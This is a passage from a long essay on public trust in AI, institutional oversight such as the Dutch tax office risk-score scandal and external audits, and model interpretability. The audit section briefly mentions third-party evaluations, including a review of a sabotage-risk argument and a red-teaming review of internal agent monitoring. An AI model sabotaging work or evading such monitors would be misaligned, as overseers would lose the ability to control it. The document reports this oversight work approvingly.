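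Comparisons between polls depend on how the answers are worded. Gillespie and colleagues found that 64% of people in advanced economies had confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, but that total includes 34% who had only "moderate" confidence. The remaining 30%, who had high confidence, are close to Pew's figure. These polls also measure the level of trust but not its source. People may distrust AI because of its makers, or distrust the makers because of what AI is doing to people's jobs.

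### One country, two chatbots

A comparison within one country avoids some of these difficulties, because everyone lives under the same rules. For *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025, all of whom had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. Each person rated the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the American chatbot ChatGPT, which people in China generally reach through workarounds. The survey measured cognitive trust, a judgement of competence and reliability, and affective trust, which includes things like willingness to share one's feelings with the chatbot.

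DeepSeek scored higher on both cognitive trust, by a very small 0.13 standard deviations, and affective trust, by a modest 0.38. Huang and colleagues then compared people whose confidence in how the Chinese government handles AI was one standard deviation below the average with people whose confidence was one standard deviation above it. The scores run from 1 to 5.

| | Less confidence in government | More confidence in government |
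|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in DeepSeek | 3.36 | 3.81 |
| Cognitive trust in ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| Affective trust in DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| Affective trust in ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 |

DeepSeek's advantage is almost absent on the left and clear on the right. This pattern is consistent with people extending their confidence in the government to products it oversees. Huang and colleagues compare the effect to a prism, which bends the same light differently depending on the glass.

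The table also shows that people with more confidence in the Chinese government gave ChatGPT higher scores too, although that government restricts access to it. The prism explains this less well. Some people may be more trusting than others, or tick higher numbers on questionnaires. If so, that could account for the rise that the two chatbots share, and only the extra rise for DeepSeek, 0.21 points of cognitive trust and 0.34 of affective trust, would need an institutional explanation. DeepSeek and ChatGPT also differ in price, style and fluency in Chinese. Many of the participants were students, and people who make the effort to use a restricted service are unlikely to be typical. The study measured everything once and at the same time, so it shows a correlation that fits the causal claim but does not establish it.

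### Experiments on institutions

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while 12.4%, or about 31, used survey experiments. They report that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI, so a patient may trust a diagnostic tool because of the health service that uses it. Surveys can show that the two are correlated, but most of the research can't show that one causes the other, because that requires randomly varying the institution or what people believe about it.

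In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2023) described police uses of AI to 4,200 people and randomly varied which agency was using it. People preferred a local sheriff's use of AI to the FBI's. Because the agency was assigned at random, this is direct evidence that the agency itself affects how people view its use of AI. The experiment also varied whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use the tool properly, which made no difference. That is worrying if public trust is supposed to follow trustworthiness, because an agency without the necessary skills is much more likely to misuse the tool.

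In *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*, Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2023) report two online experiments about government AI projects. They told participants about safeguards such as legal compliance, human involvement in decisions and protection against discrimination, but this had little or no effect on trust or on support for the projects. People's existing views on privacy, government and AI were much better predictors of both.

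This is hard to reconcile with the 83% of people in the Melbourne study who said that assurances would make them more willing to trust AI. People may be poor at predicting their own reactions, or they may agree with any sensible-sounding safeguard on a list. Knowles and Richards could fairly reply that trust grows from watching rules work over years, not from reading a paragraph about them, and no short experiment can rule that out. Still, the experiments so far support only part of their theory. Who runs a system affects trust in it, but brief descriptions of oversight barely do.

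### When distrust favours the machine

Low confidence in institutions sometimes goes with greater trust in AI, although the theory also assumes that confidence in institutions carries over to AI. In a study of online content moderation, *Does Distrust in Humans Predict Greater Trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2024) found that users who distrusted other people tended to be more positive about machines. Someone who expects human moderators to be biased may well prefer software. The finding is a correlation because the study measured users' distrust rather than manipulating it.

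Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, call these two routes "stewardship", where people welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it, and "substitution", where they welcome it because they distrust the people it might replace. Their analysis of the World Values Survey, published in October 2026, covers 40,960 people in 24 countries, of whom 33,803 gave an opinion on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. That question is broader than whether to trust a particular system.

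A statistical model used people's other answers to predict whether they thought AI was good or bad. Given one person with each view, it correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better. This was among the leading predictors in every country, far more consistently than any question about institutions. Trust in other people and confidence in social media were associated with a favourable view of AI, but some measures of confidence in government and political leaders were associated with an unfavourable one once other answers were taken into account.

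Flanders and Nungsari also sorted people into eleven groups by their general values, leaving out their opinion of AI. The group most favourable to AI, at 62%, consisted of secular individualists with rather weak confidence in institutions. The "institution-trusting civic joiners" were slightly below average, at 56%. The difference between these two groups looks like substitution. But among the secular individualists, those who thought better of institutions were also more favourable to AI, which looks like stewardship. Both patterns can hold at once because the groups differ in many ways besides institutional confidence. The differences between groups are small, and account for under 1% of the variation between individuals.

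The survey had no question about whether people wanted AI to replace anyone, so it cannot show that either route is real. Flanders and Nungsari propose an experiment that would describe systems with the same capabilities and vary who deploys them, who owns them, who benefits and how much human oversight they have. One could add a question about whom the system replaces. If substitution is real, people who distrust the tax office should prefer an AI system that decides in place of officials over one that advises them.

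### A risk score at the Dutch tax office

Someone may prefer software to a biased official, but officials may still decide how to act on the software's output. In the Netherlands, such decisions seriously harmed parents who claimed childcare benefit.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory.

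The consequences of being under suspicion came from rules rather than the model. The tax authority stopped payments while it investigated. It interpreted the law as requiring parents who could not document a small part of their own contribution to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until 2019. Officials refused ordinary repayment plans to parents they labelled grossly negligent. Some parents who asked to see their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

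Under different rules, a high score could have led to a phone call about a missing receipt. Many of the affected parents came under suspicion through investigations of whole childminding agencies, with no score involved. The harm therefore depended on the institution and did not require the model. Still, the model's treatment of foreign nationality as a warning sign would be discriminatory even if it led only to a phone call, and an engineer could have found that fault by looking at the inputs.

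The case is also evidence against the idea that visible institutions are enough. The Netherlands had courts, a privacy regulator and a parliament, but for years they did not stop the tax authority. Parents and their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the practice. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

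By Knowles and Richards's account, such public sanctions should restore some confidence. But the sanctions also showed the public that the safeguards had failed, and they came after families had lost their savings. In Dutch surveys, trust in parliament and government fell steeply in the following years. The scandal was probably one of several causes, since trust had been unusually high early in the pandemic and was likely to fall anyway. The scandal's effect on trust is clearer among the parents, because the office they had trusted to treat them fairly had not deserved that trust.

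### Checking what developers claim

Outsiders could have caught the use of nationality years earlier if they had been given access. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote about this kind of access in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They argued that statements of ethical principle give outsiders nothing to check, and that developers should make verifiable claims, which are specific enough for evidence and argument to show how likely they are to be true. For example, a developer could say "we delete customers' messages after 30 days" instead of "we respect privacy".

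Brundage and colleagues proposed ten ways to support such claims. Some involve people: independent audits, red teams that attack a system to find its faults, payments to anyone who reports a bias or safety problem, and a shared record of incidents. Others involve software, such as logs that let an investigator reconstruct what a system did, better methods for interpreting models, and techniques for training on data without exposing it. The rest concern hardware. If chips recorded precisely how much computing a training run used, a developer could back up a claim about its size. They also wanted public funding for academics' computing, because a university that can't afford to run large models can't test companies' claims about them.

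How much an auditor can establish depends on what the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them examine and modify the model's internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results.

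Suppose an auditor wants to check the claim that the hospital's risk score catches 80% of patients who decline. With black-box access, the auditor can run old patient records through the software and count how many of the patients who declined were flagged. But if the maker used those same records in training, the result will look better than it should, and the auditor can discover this only by examining the training data. Neither kind of access would show that staff on the west ward mute the alert, so somebody would have to visit the ward to find that out.

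Developers of the most advanced models have accepted some outside scrutiny. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. That summer, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, also tested GPT-5 before its release. OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. METR had to take those answers largely on trust, and it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved its report before publication. In the autumn, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that one of its models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. This is more informative than a simple pass because readers can see which steps of the argument an outsider accepts.

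*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. A company could use these levels to state how thoroughly outsiders had checked it, which the term "independently tested" now leaves unclear. In October 2026, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a review of how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally.

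All of these reviews were voluntary. A company that can choose its auditor, limit the auditor's access and approve the text has considerable control over the outcome, even if the auditor is scrupulous. A law requiring companies to admit auditors would reduce that control, but financial auditing suggests it would not remove it. The law requires companies to have their accounts audited, yet they still pay the auditors, who have missed some very large frauds.

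Audits can also improve AI without affecting public trust. Few people read them, and Kleizen and colleagues' results suggest that a short notice saying experts have checked a system would change few minds. Audits may affect the public mainly through other people, such as a hospital buyer who rejects a product or a journalist who reports that a regulator has withdrawn one. Trust formed this way can be warranted, as long as the auditors were free to publish a bad result and somebody would have acted on it.

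## To whom, and for what, is a model interpretable?

An auditor with full access to a hospital's software and a patient who knows only their own risk score may both want the model that produced the score to be interpretable. The auditor wants to find the model's faults, while the patient wants to know why no doctor came, so information that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

### Several goals under one name

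Papers on machine learning often call models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers want interpretability for different reasons. They may want users to trust the model, or they may want to discover causes, find out whether the model will work in new conditions, give a decision-maker more information, or check that decisions are fair. Engineers test models by comparing predictions with the right answers, and Lipton argues that people ask for interpretability when they care about something this test leaves out. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring model to be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, but law and ethics are hard to express as a number to maximise.

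One of Lipton's examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because those in the data had died less often, as hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital using the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given these patients less treatment and put them in danger. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would probably notice the problem. But a researcher looking for causes could not conclude from the same information that asthma protects people, because the model had learned only that asthma and survival were correlated.

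Lipton also separates understanding how a model works from receiving an explanation afterwards, such as a list of similar past cases. People explain their own decisions only in the second way, since they don't know how their brains reached them. Such explanations can be plausible but unfaithful, meaning they misdescribe the process that produced the output. Lipton therefore asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which meaning they intend and, if they rely on explanations given afterwards, to show that these achieve a stated purpose.

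### Why this rather than that?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes, not all of them, and find causes more satisfying than probabilities. People also adapt their explanations to what the listener already seems to know.

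Miller imagines software that identifies insects and spiders in photographs. In this simplified example, a beetle has six legs and two eyes, a fly has six legs and five eyes, and a spider has eight of each. If the software labels a photograph "beetle", the number of legs is a good explanation for a user who expected a spider. It doesn't help a user who expected a fly, because flies also have six legs, so that explanation should mention the eyes. A method that ranks features by their overall importance would give both users the same list.

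Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer. As Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) point out in *Explainable AI*, the person explaining needs to know only what differs between the two cases, not every cause of the outcome.

The explanations people find natural may not be the ones they need. Miller says that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. A bank could satisfy a rejected applicant with two familiar reasons while leaving out a third that the applicant could have challenged. Miller's survey also concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, whereas an engineer looking for a fault may well prefer a long list of causes.

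### Six roles around a model

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, define interpretability partly by what someone can do with the information a system provides. They distinguish six roles:

- Creators build or own the system.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions based on those outputs.
- Decision subjects are the people whom the decisions affect.
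- Data subjects are the people whose personal data the creators used to train it.
- Examiners audit or investigate it.

One person can have several roles. A driver who uses a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision subject. In a bank, by contrast, the employee who meets the customer may only pass on a decision that follows from rules set by senior staff, so Tomsett and colleagues count the senior staff as the executors. They disagreed about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor in medicine, since the doctor is responsible for the treatment but the patient chooses whether to have it. The answer affects design, because software that gives explanations only to the doctor leaves out the patient, who may be making the decision.

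Data subjects are easy to forget because they may never see an output. Someone who asks a company to delete their data might want to know whether the deletion will change the model. A neural network won't change until the company retrains it, and an explanation of any single output would not tell them this.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that such roles are too broad and too static, and that schemes based on them conflate what people know with what they need. An auditor with little training in machine learning may want the feature-by-feature detail that these schemes associate with developers. Needs also change during a project. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* that people who build, test and use models inside companies negotiate interpretability at successive stages of the work. A person's role is therefore only a rough guide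 to the questions they need to answer.

### One refused loan

As an illustration, rather than an established definition, one can express interpretability as a relation:

*Model M, through explanation E, is interpretable to person U for task T in setting C if U can answer the questions that T raises.*

The answers have to be correct, because otherwise a persuasive falsehood would count as making a model interpretable. The setting includes how much time the person has and whom they can ask.

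Suppose a woman applies for a loan at a bank that lends only to people who score at least 600 points. The bank's model simply adds up points, and she scores 550. An average applicant scores 620, and the bank's software can list how each fact about her changed her score compared with that average.

| Fact about the applicant | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Debt repayments take 42% of her income | −36 |
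| Two late payments in the past year | −25 |
| Her postcode | −11 |
| Eight months in her current job | −8 |
| Ten years as a customer of the bank | +10 |
| **Total** | **−70** |

The list is completely faithful, and the model is about as simple as a credit model can be. If people still can't answer their questions, the cause is not a complicated model or a misleading explanation.

The applicant wants to be approved next time. She loses the most points for her debt repayments, but reducing them to the average would bring her only to 586. Removing the late payments alone would bring her to 575. She would need to do both, which would bring her to 611. She can work this out only if she knows the threshold and that the points add up. Even then, she can't tell how long a late payment counts against her or how many points she would gain by paying off half the debt.

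She can at least check whether she paid late twice. Lipton argues that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it contains claims that could turn out to be false and there is some way to change the decision if they are. The list meets the first condition, but the second depends on the bank having an appeals procedure.

The loan officer has to decide whether to refer the case to a senior colleague. The list of factors the model counted makes it easier to notice what was left out, for example that most of the repayments are for a car loan that ends next month. But the list doesn't show whether the bank would accept this as a reason for an exception, or what other officers have done in similar cases.

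A developer can confirm from the list that the model calculated the score correctly. The developer would need the records of thousands of earlier loans to find out whether two late payments deserve a penalty of 25 points. The developer would also miss an error in the bank's payment data, since a payment wrongly recorded as late looks the same as one that was late.

A regulator checking for discrimination learns that the postcode lowered the applicant's score by 11 points. This is a useful lead if the postcode is closely associated with ethnicity. But a single refusal can't show whether the bank rejects borrowers from one ethnic group more often than equally reliable borrowers from another, and this applicant would have been below the threshold even without the penalty. The regulator needs refusal and repayment rates for each group. If the investigation is a year later, the regulator also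 needs the explanation as it stood on the day of the refusal, so the system must either store its explanations or be able to reproduce them exactly, as Tomsett and colleagues note.

*Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, recommends detailed dashboards for developers and much simpler explanations for consumers, such as that a late payment lowered their credit score. That explanation could be too simple for an applicant who then pays every bill on time for a year and is refused again because of her debts.

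The bank may have reasons not to tell her more. Lipton notes that people can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. If many applicants did this, the model would become less accurate. Better explanation methods can't resolve this conflict, because the applicant and the bank want different things.

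An engineer could fairly object that the bank's model is perfectly interpretable, and that these four people just need other information as well. This usage is consistent, and an invented example can't refute the objection. But it would let a bank truthfully advertise an "interpretable" model to customers who can't find out from it how to get a loan. Treating interpretability as a relation has the practical advantage that anyone who calls a model interpretable has to say who can answer which questions.

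### Who did what, when and why

The loan officer would like to know what colleagues did in similar cases. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposes showing this kind of information, which it calls social transparency, next to an AI system's recommendation. Users would see who did what with earlier recommendations, when and why. These four elements came out of workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies.

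The researchers then interviewed 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems at work. Each played a salesperson quoting a price to a client. A mock-up of an AI tool recommended $100 and listed the factors behind the recommendation, such as the cost price and sales targets. Participants chose a price and rated their confidence in it out of ten. The interviewer then showed them how often teammates had sold at the recommended price, along with the decisions and comments of three earlier users. One of these users, a director, had priced below cost to keep a customer.

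The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3. Some participants said they now trusted the AI less and themselves more. Of the four elements, participants ranked what colleagues had done and why well above who those colleagues were and when they did it.

The client was fictional, so nobody can say whether $73.80 was a better price. Participants may have copied the director, whose discount one of them described as permission to do the same. The study had no comparison group, and Ehsan and colleagues present it as a way of developing the idea rather than testing it. Participants also worried that people would follow the majority, that managers would use the records for surveillance, and that there would be too many comments to read. Some doubted that busy colleagues would write comments at all.

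It is also debatable whether social transparency explains the AI. The director's comment helps a salesperson decide whether to quote $100, but it has nothing to do with why the model recommended $100. Ehsan and colleagues include it because they define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question, and the salesperson may be asking "why should I accept this?" *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that the method works even when the model is a complete black box. This helps companies that buy models they can't inspect, but it also shows that much of the information is about the workplace. The record of past sales comes closer to explaining the model, since it can show a salesperson where the recommendations tend to be wrong. If interpretability means understanding why a model gives its outputs, only part of social transparency contributes to it.

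### A pricing tool that few people used

Social transparency has also been tried in a real sales department. Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, describe a large technology company that spent $5 million on a pricing tool, which they call Kuro. Sales were typically worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro was 90% accurate and showed a confidence level and the three most important features for each recommendation. Only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful. The company brought in one of the researchers to find out why.

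Junior sellers saw Kuro, an expensive tool, as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it. Senior sellers thought they knew better. One seller didn't know what the confidence figure referred to or what to do with it. Kuro was designed for one person working alone, but a team of about five usually served each client, and sellers often walked over to ask a colleague instead. Anyone who overrode a recommendation faced audits and had to escalate the matter. New sellers didn't know how far they could depart from a recommended price, and they wanted to see what experienced colleagues had done.

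The researchers began with a shared spreadsheet. When a recommendation seemed borderline, sellers recorded whether they had accepted it and gave a tweet-length reason. Within a week there were more than 400 entries, and sellers had started voting for the useful ones. Use of Kuro rose to 42%. The company then added the same information to the tool, next to each recommendation, and use rose to 87%. Sellers also said they understood Kuro better.

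The original 10% is good evidence that accuracy and a list of important features were not enough to get people to use the tool. The later figures are harder to interpret because there was no comparison group and the sellers had spent a year with researchers who asked about their problems and involved them in the redesign. The study measured how many people used Kuro, not whether they set better prices or could predict when it would be wrong. Still, use quadrupled within about a week of a change that did not affect the model, which is hard to explain except by the spreadsheet and the attention that came with it.

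The same researchers worked with a cybersecurity company whose tool, which they call Atlas, recommended changes to firewalls. Atlas was 92% accurate, but only 2% of analysts used it. The analysts all knew about a colleague who had lost her job after following a mistaken recommendation to close some network ports. One asked why he should trust something that had "no skin in the game". The company added a record of past decisions, showing each colleague's years of experience but not their name. Within a month, 93% of analysts were using Atlas.

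By then, however, the company had also changed its training and renegotiated its contract with the model's supplier to reduce the analysts' liability. Analysts who no longer expect to be fired for the tool's mistakes have a good reason to use it, even if they understand it no better. The rise from 2% to 93% is therefore clearer support for the practical claim that organisations should change their rules as well as their models than for any claim about interpretability.

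### What would a good controller do?

Air traffic controllers have to understand much more than someone deciding whether to accept a price. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath et al., 2026) reports the first findings of a study in which controllers thought aloud while watching two AI agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, followed rules and decided on one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, calculated the best combination of routes for several aircraft at once.

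When controllers selected an aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with it. It also listed the agent's recent instructions and, for Falcon, showed the planned routes. The researchers chose these features after talking to controllers, who themselves think in terms of relevant traffic and plans.

The controllers used the display to criticise the agents. Hawk had treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the difference was only 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing". At that rate the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain five nautical miles, the minimum distance controllers must keep between aircraft at similar heights. In another case, Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. The controllers could see what Hawk was doing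 but couldn't understand why, and described it as "over controlling".

The controllers were asking whether a good controller would do the same, and they could answer only because they knew what good controlling looks like. A layperson could see the same highlighted aircraft without knowing that 12 knots hardly matters. Procter and colleagues report that an agent can be transparent and safe and still fail to win controllers' trust if it doesn't meet their professional standards. Their trust resembles what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust, but here the standard of good reasoning is a professional one that controllers learn from training and from each other.

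The agents' design also mattered, as controllers found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon, whose full set of plans was "a lot to interpret". The findings are preliminary. The researchers don't report how many controllers took part, and they don't compare the display with one without the explanations. Professional standards could also mislead, because an agent that optimises many routes together might find a safe and efficient solution that no controller would have chosen, and controllers might mark it down for being unfamiliar. To tell whether a solution was bad or just unusual, researchers would have to compare the controllers' verdicts with delays, fuel use and losses of separation.

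### Explanations from outside the model

Explaining a model's output sometimes requires looking beyond both the model and the workplace. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that some outputs need "socio-structural" explanations, which refer to the institutions, norms and economic conditions that shaped those outputs. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. The explanation has to mention both that hers was the best paper and that the teacher had fixed the number of As. Saying only that she wrote a thoughtful and original paper is not enough, because several students might have done that.

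Their main case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues had found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally ill. The algorithm predicted health costs as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score.

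A conventional explanation would correctly identify past costs as an important feature. A doctor who read it might conclude that a patient with low costs was fairly healthy. Smart and Kasirzadeh say the explanation also has to include the reasons Black patients had low costs, which were less access to care and less investment by the health system in their communities.

Miller's point about contrasts helps to show when a structural explanation is needed to supplement the technical one. If a doctor asks why one patient scored 40 rather than 60, the patient's low costs are an adequate answer. But explaining why equally ill Black and white patients get different scores requires explaining why their costs differ, and nothing inside the model can explain that.

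Comparing the scores with patients' actual health was enough to detect the fault, without any theory of society. But to repair it, an engineer has to choose a better measure of need, and one who doesn't know why costs are misleading could easily choose another measure with the same defect. The number of visits to a specialist, for example, also depends on access to care.

Structural explanations are harder to check than a list of points. In Smart and Kasirzadeh's hypothetical example, a hiring model lowers the scores of people with career breaks, and they attribute its effect on women to expectations about childcare. This explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about society, so ruling out other causes would require evidence from outside the model. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that structural explanations require sociological expertise, which many engineers lack, and are not useful in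 every case. Highlighting the important pixels may be enough to explain a model that sorts photographs of cats and dogs.

They could be useful for the postcode in the loan example. The bank can show that earlier borrowers from that area missed more payments, which accounts for the 11 points. Those borrowers may have missed payments because local wages were low, or because lenders had charged them higher interest than people elsewhere with the same income. In the second case the model would penalise the applicant for how lenders had treated her neighbours, and a regulator could discover this only from the area's lending history.

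## How much of interpretability depends on the model itself?

The bank in the loan example could list exactly how many points each fact took off the applicant's score, because its model only adds up points. Most models combine their inputs in more complicated ways, and the explanation often comes from separate software that estimates which inputs mattered. If the estimate is wrong but sounds reasonable, neither the applicant nor the loan officer will notice. People can check the estimate only by examining the model.

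### Testing an explanation

Suppose the hospital's software gives a patient a score of 78, and the screen lists a fast pulse and falling blood pressure as the reasons. Nurses find this convincing, since the same signs would worry them. An engineer can check it by changing the inputs:

1. Replace the patient's pulse and blood pressure with readings typical of the ward, leave everything else alone and run the software again. The score drops to 74.
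2. Restore those readings and replace something the screen did not list, the number of blood tests that doctors have ordered that day. The score drops to 45.
3. Repeat both changes for several hundred patients, in case this one was an oddity.

With a normal pulse and blood pressure, the patient would still have scored above the ward's threshold of 70. If the pattern holds, the explanation is unfaithful. The model is responding mainly to the blood tests, which doctors order when they are already worried, so a high score adds little to what the doctors know.

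This test has weaknesses. A patient with a normal pulse but otherwise very abnormal readings may be unlike anyone in the training data, so the model's output for that combination may mean little. The software may also receive the pulse twice, from the bedside monitor and from the nurse's chart. Replacing one copy would then change nothing, even if the output depends heavily on the pulse.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, define a stricter test, which holds the features an explanation cites fixed and asks whether any change to the others could alter the prediction. One of their examples is a small decision tree for noughts and crosses, with five yes-or-no features. For one position, the third and fifth features are enough, because the prediction stays the same for all eight combinations of the other three. Both are needed, because changing either one alone reverses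 the prediction. Software can check this exactly for trees and rule lists. A large neural network has far too many combinations to check, so engineers usually have to test a sample.

No nurse takes part in this test, which is good evidence that the definitional claim does not hold for faithfulness. An explanation that misdescribes the calculation does so for every reader. The engineer must choose what to replace a reading with, and that choice depends on the question being asked, such as why this patient scored higher than a typical one. But once the engineer has settled the question, anyone who repeats the test should get the same result.

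A model can reproduce another model's predictions without explaining them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that included race, and accused the program of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can match the predictions of one that uses only age and criminal history, while misrepresenting how that model makes them. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Defendants could still object that its predictions are harsher on Black people, but that objection needs different evidence, because it concerns outcomes.

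### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read directly, such as short lists of rules, instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret to follow. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same model, Rudin argues, and nobody would need the black box. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If a court used an explanation that agreed with the model 90% of the time, the explanation would be wrong for one defendant in ten, and the judge couldn't tell which defendants those were.

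This argument is too strong in general, because an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. By Rudin's own account, COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. That statement is completely true even though it explains only a little about COMPAS. The argument does hold for explanations from software that substitutes an approximation for the model, which are the kind Rudin mainly has in mind.

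Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, as people often assume, at least for data made up of meaningful facts such as age or number of convictions. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results, fixing mistakes they found in the data and trying again.

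COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person to predict rearrest. Three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes are just as accurate, and they leave less room for typing errors. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, nearly three-quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake. Both COMPAS and the three rules leave out the seriousness of the current crime. A judge who reads the rules can see this and allow for it, but many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves it out.

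Rudin would let deployers use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives only if they first proved that no interpretable model was about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this requirement would keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions. Companies have little reason to adopt it voluntarily, because a firm that charges for each prediction can't make much money from a model made up of three rules that anyone can copy. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* adds that firms that have invested heavily in black boxes have an incentive to market explanations for them. Rudin sees policy as the only solution to this commercial problem, so the leading case for building interpretability into the model also calls for regulating organisations.

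The evidence that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy is much better for tabular data than for images and text. Rudin argued that designers could build some interpretability into image models without making them less accurate, but nobody has a short list of rules that can replace a modern language model.

Rudin also rejects any all-purpose definition of interpretability, and describes an interpretable model as one constrained so that it is "useful to someone" or obeys what experts know about the subject. Rudin thereby concedes a good deal to the definitional claim. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* shows how the intended user can shape a model's design. The researchers kept each set of rules for assessing children with torso injuries to fewer than ten logical steps so that doctors could apply it on the spot. That limit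 comes from the pace of emergency medicine, and an auditor with a month to review the rules could manage far more steps.

Short models can also mislead the people who read them. Suppose a hospital adopts a decision tree that first splits patients by whether they are over 75. For older patients, the tree recommends calling a doctor if the pulse is above 120 or the blood pressure is low. For the rest, it recommends calling only if the pulse is above 120. A nurse whose 80-year-old patient has a pulse of 130 follows the branch and tells the family that the doctor is coming because of the patient's age and pulse. But age made no difference, because the tree recommends calling a doctor for any patient with a pulse of 130.

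Most people would spot a superfluous condition in a tree with three questions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show that a branch of a larger tree can contain any number of them, and argue that people will usually fail to find them by reading. In their experiments, explanations read off trees and rule lists often contained considerable redundancy. They still see a reason to use these models, because software can quickly compute an explanation with no superfluous conditions. Their reply therefore weakens the idea that a short model needs no explanation more than it weakens Rudin's case against black boxes.

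### Trust without looking inside

Doctors use many things they can't explain, and the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not demand more of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and medical theories that seemed to explain a treatment have often turned out to be wrong. London would rather have good evidence that a system is accurate for its intended use. Watson and colleagues go further and hold, as *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports, that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

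The comparison with drugs is fair, but it assumes a system of testing and oversight. Patients can take a drug that nobody fully understands because companies must run trials, regulators read the results and doctors report side effects. A hospital that buys opaque software without a similar system has only the maker's assurance that it works.

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) makes a general argument for this position. It describes a ladder of access to a model, which the hospital's risk score can illustrate.

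| Level | Access | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware that the model exists | A patient whom nobody has told |
| 1 | Aware of it, with limited ability to run it | A nurse who sees scores for current patients |
| 2 | Able to run it at will, but not to see inside | A hospital engineer with old patient records |
| 3 | Able to run it and to understand its workings | A developer, if the model is interpretable |

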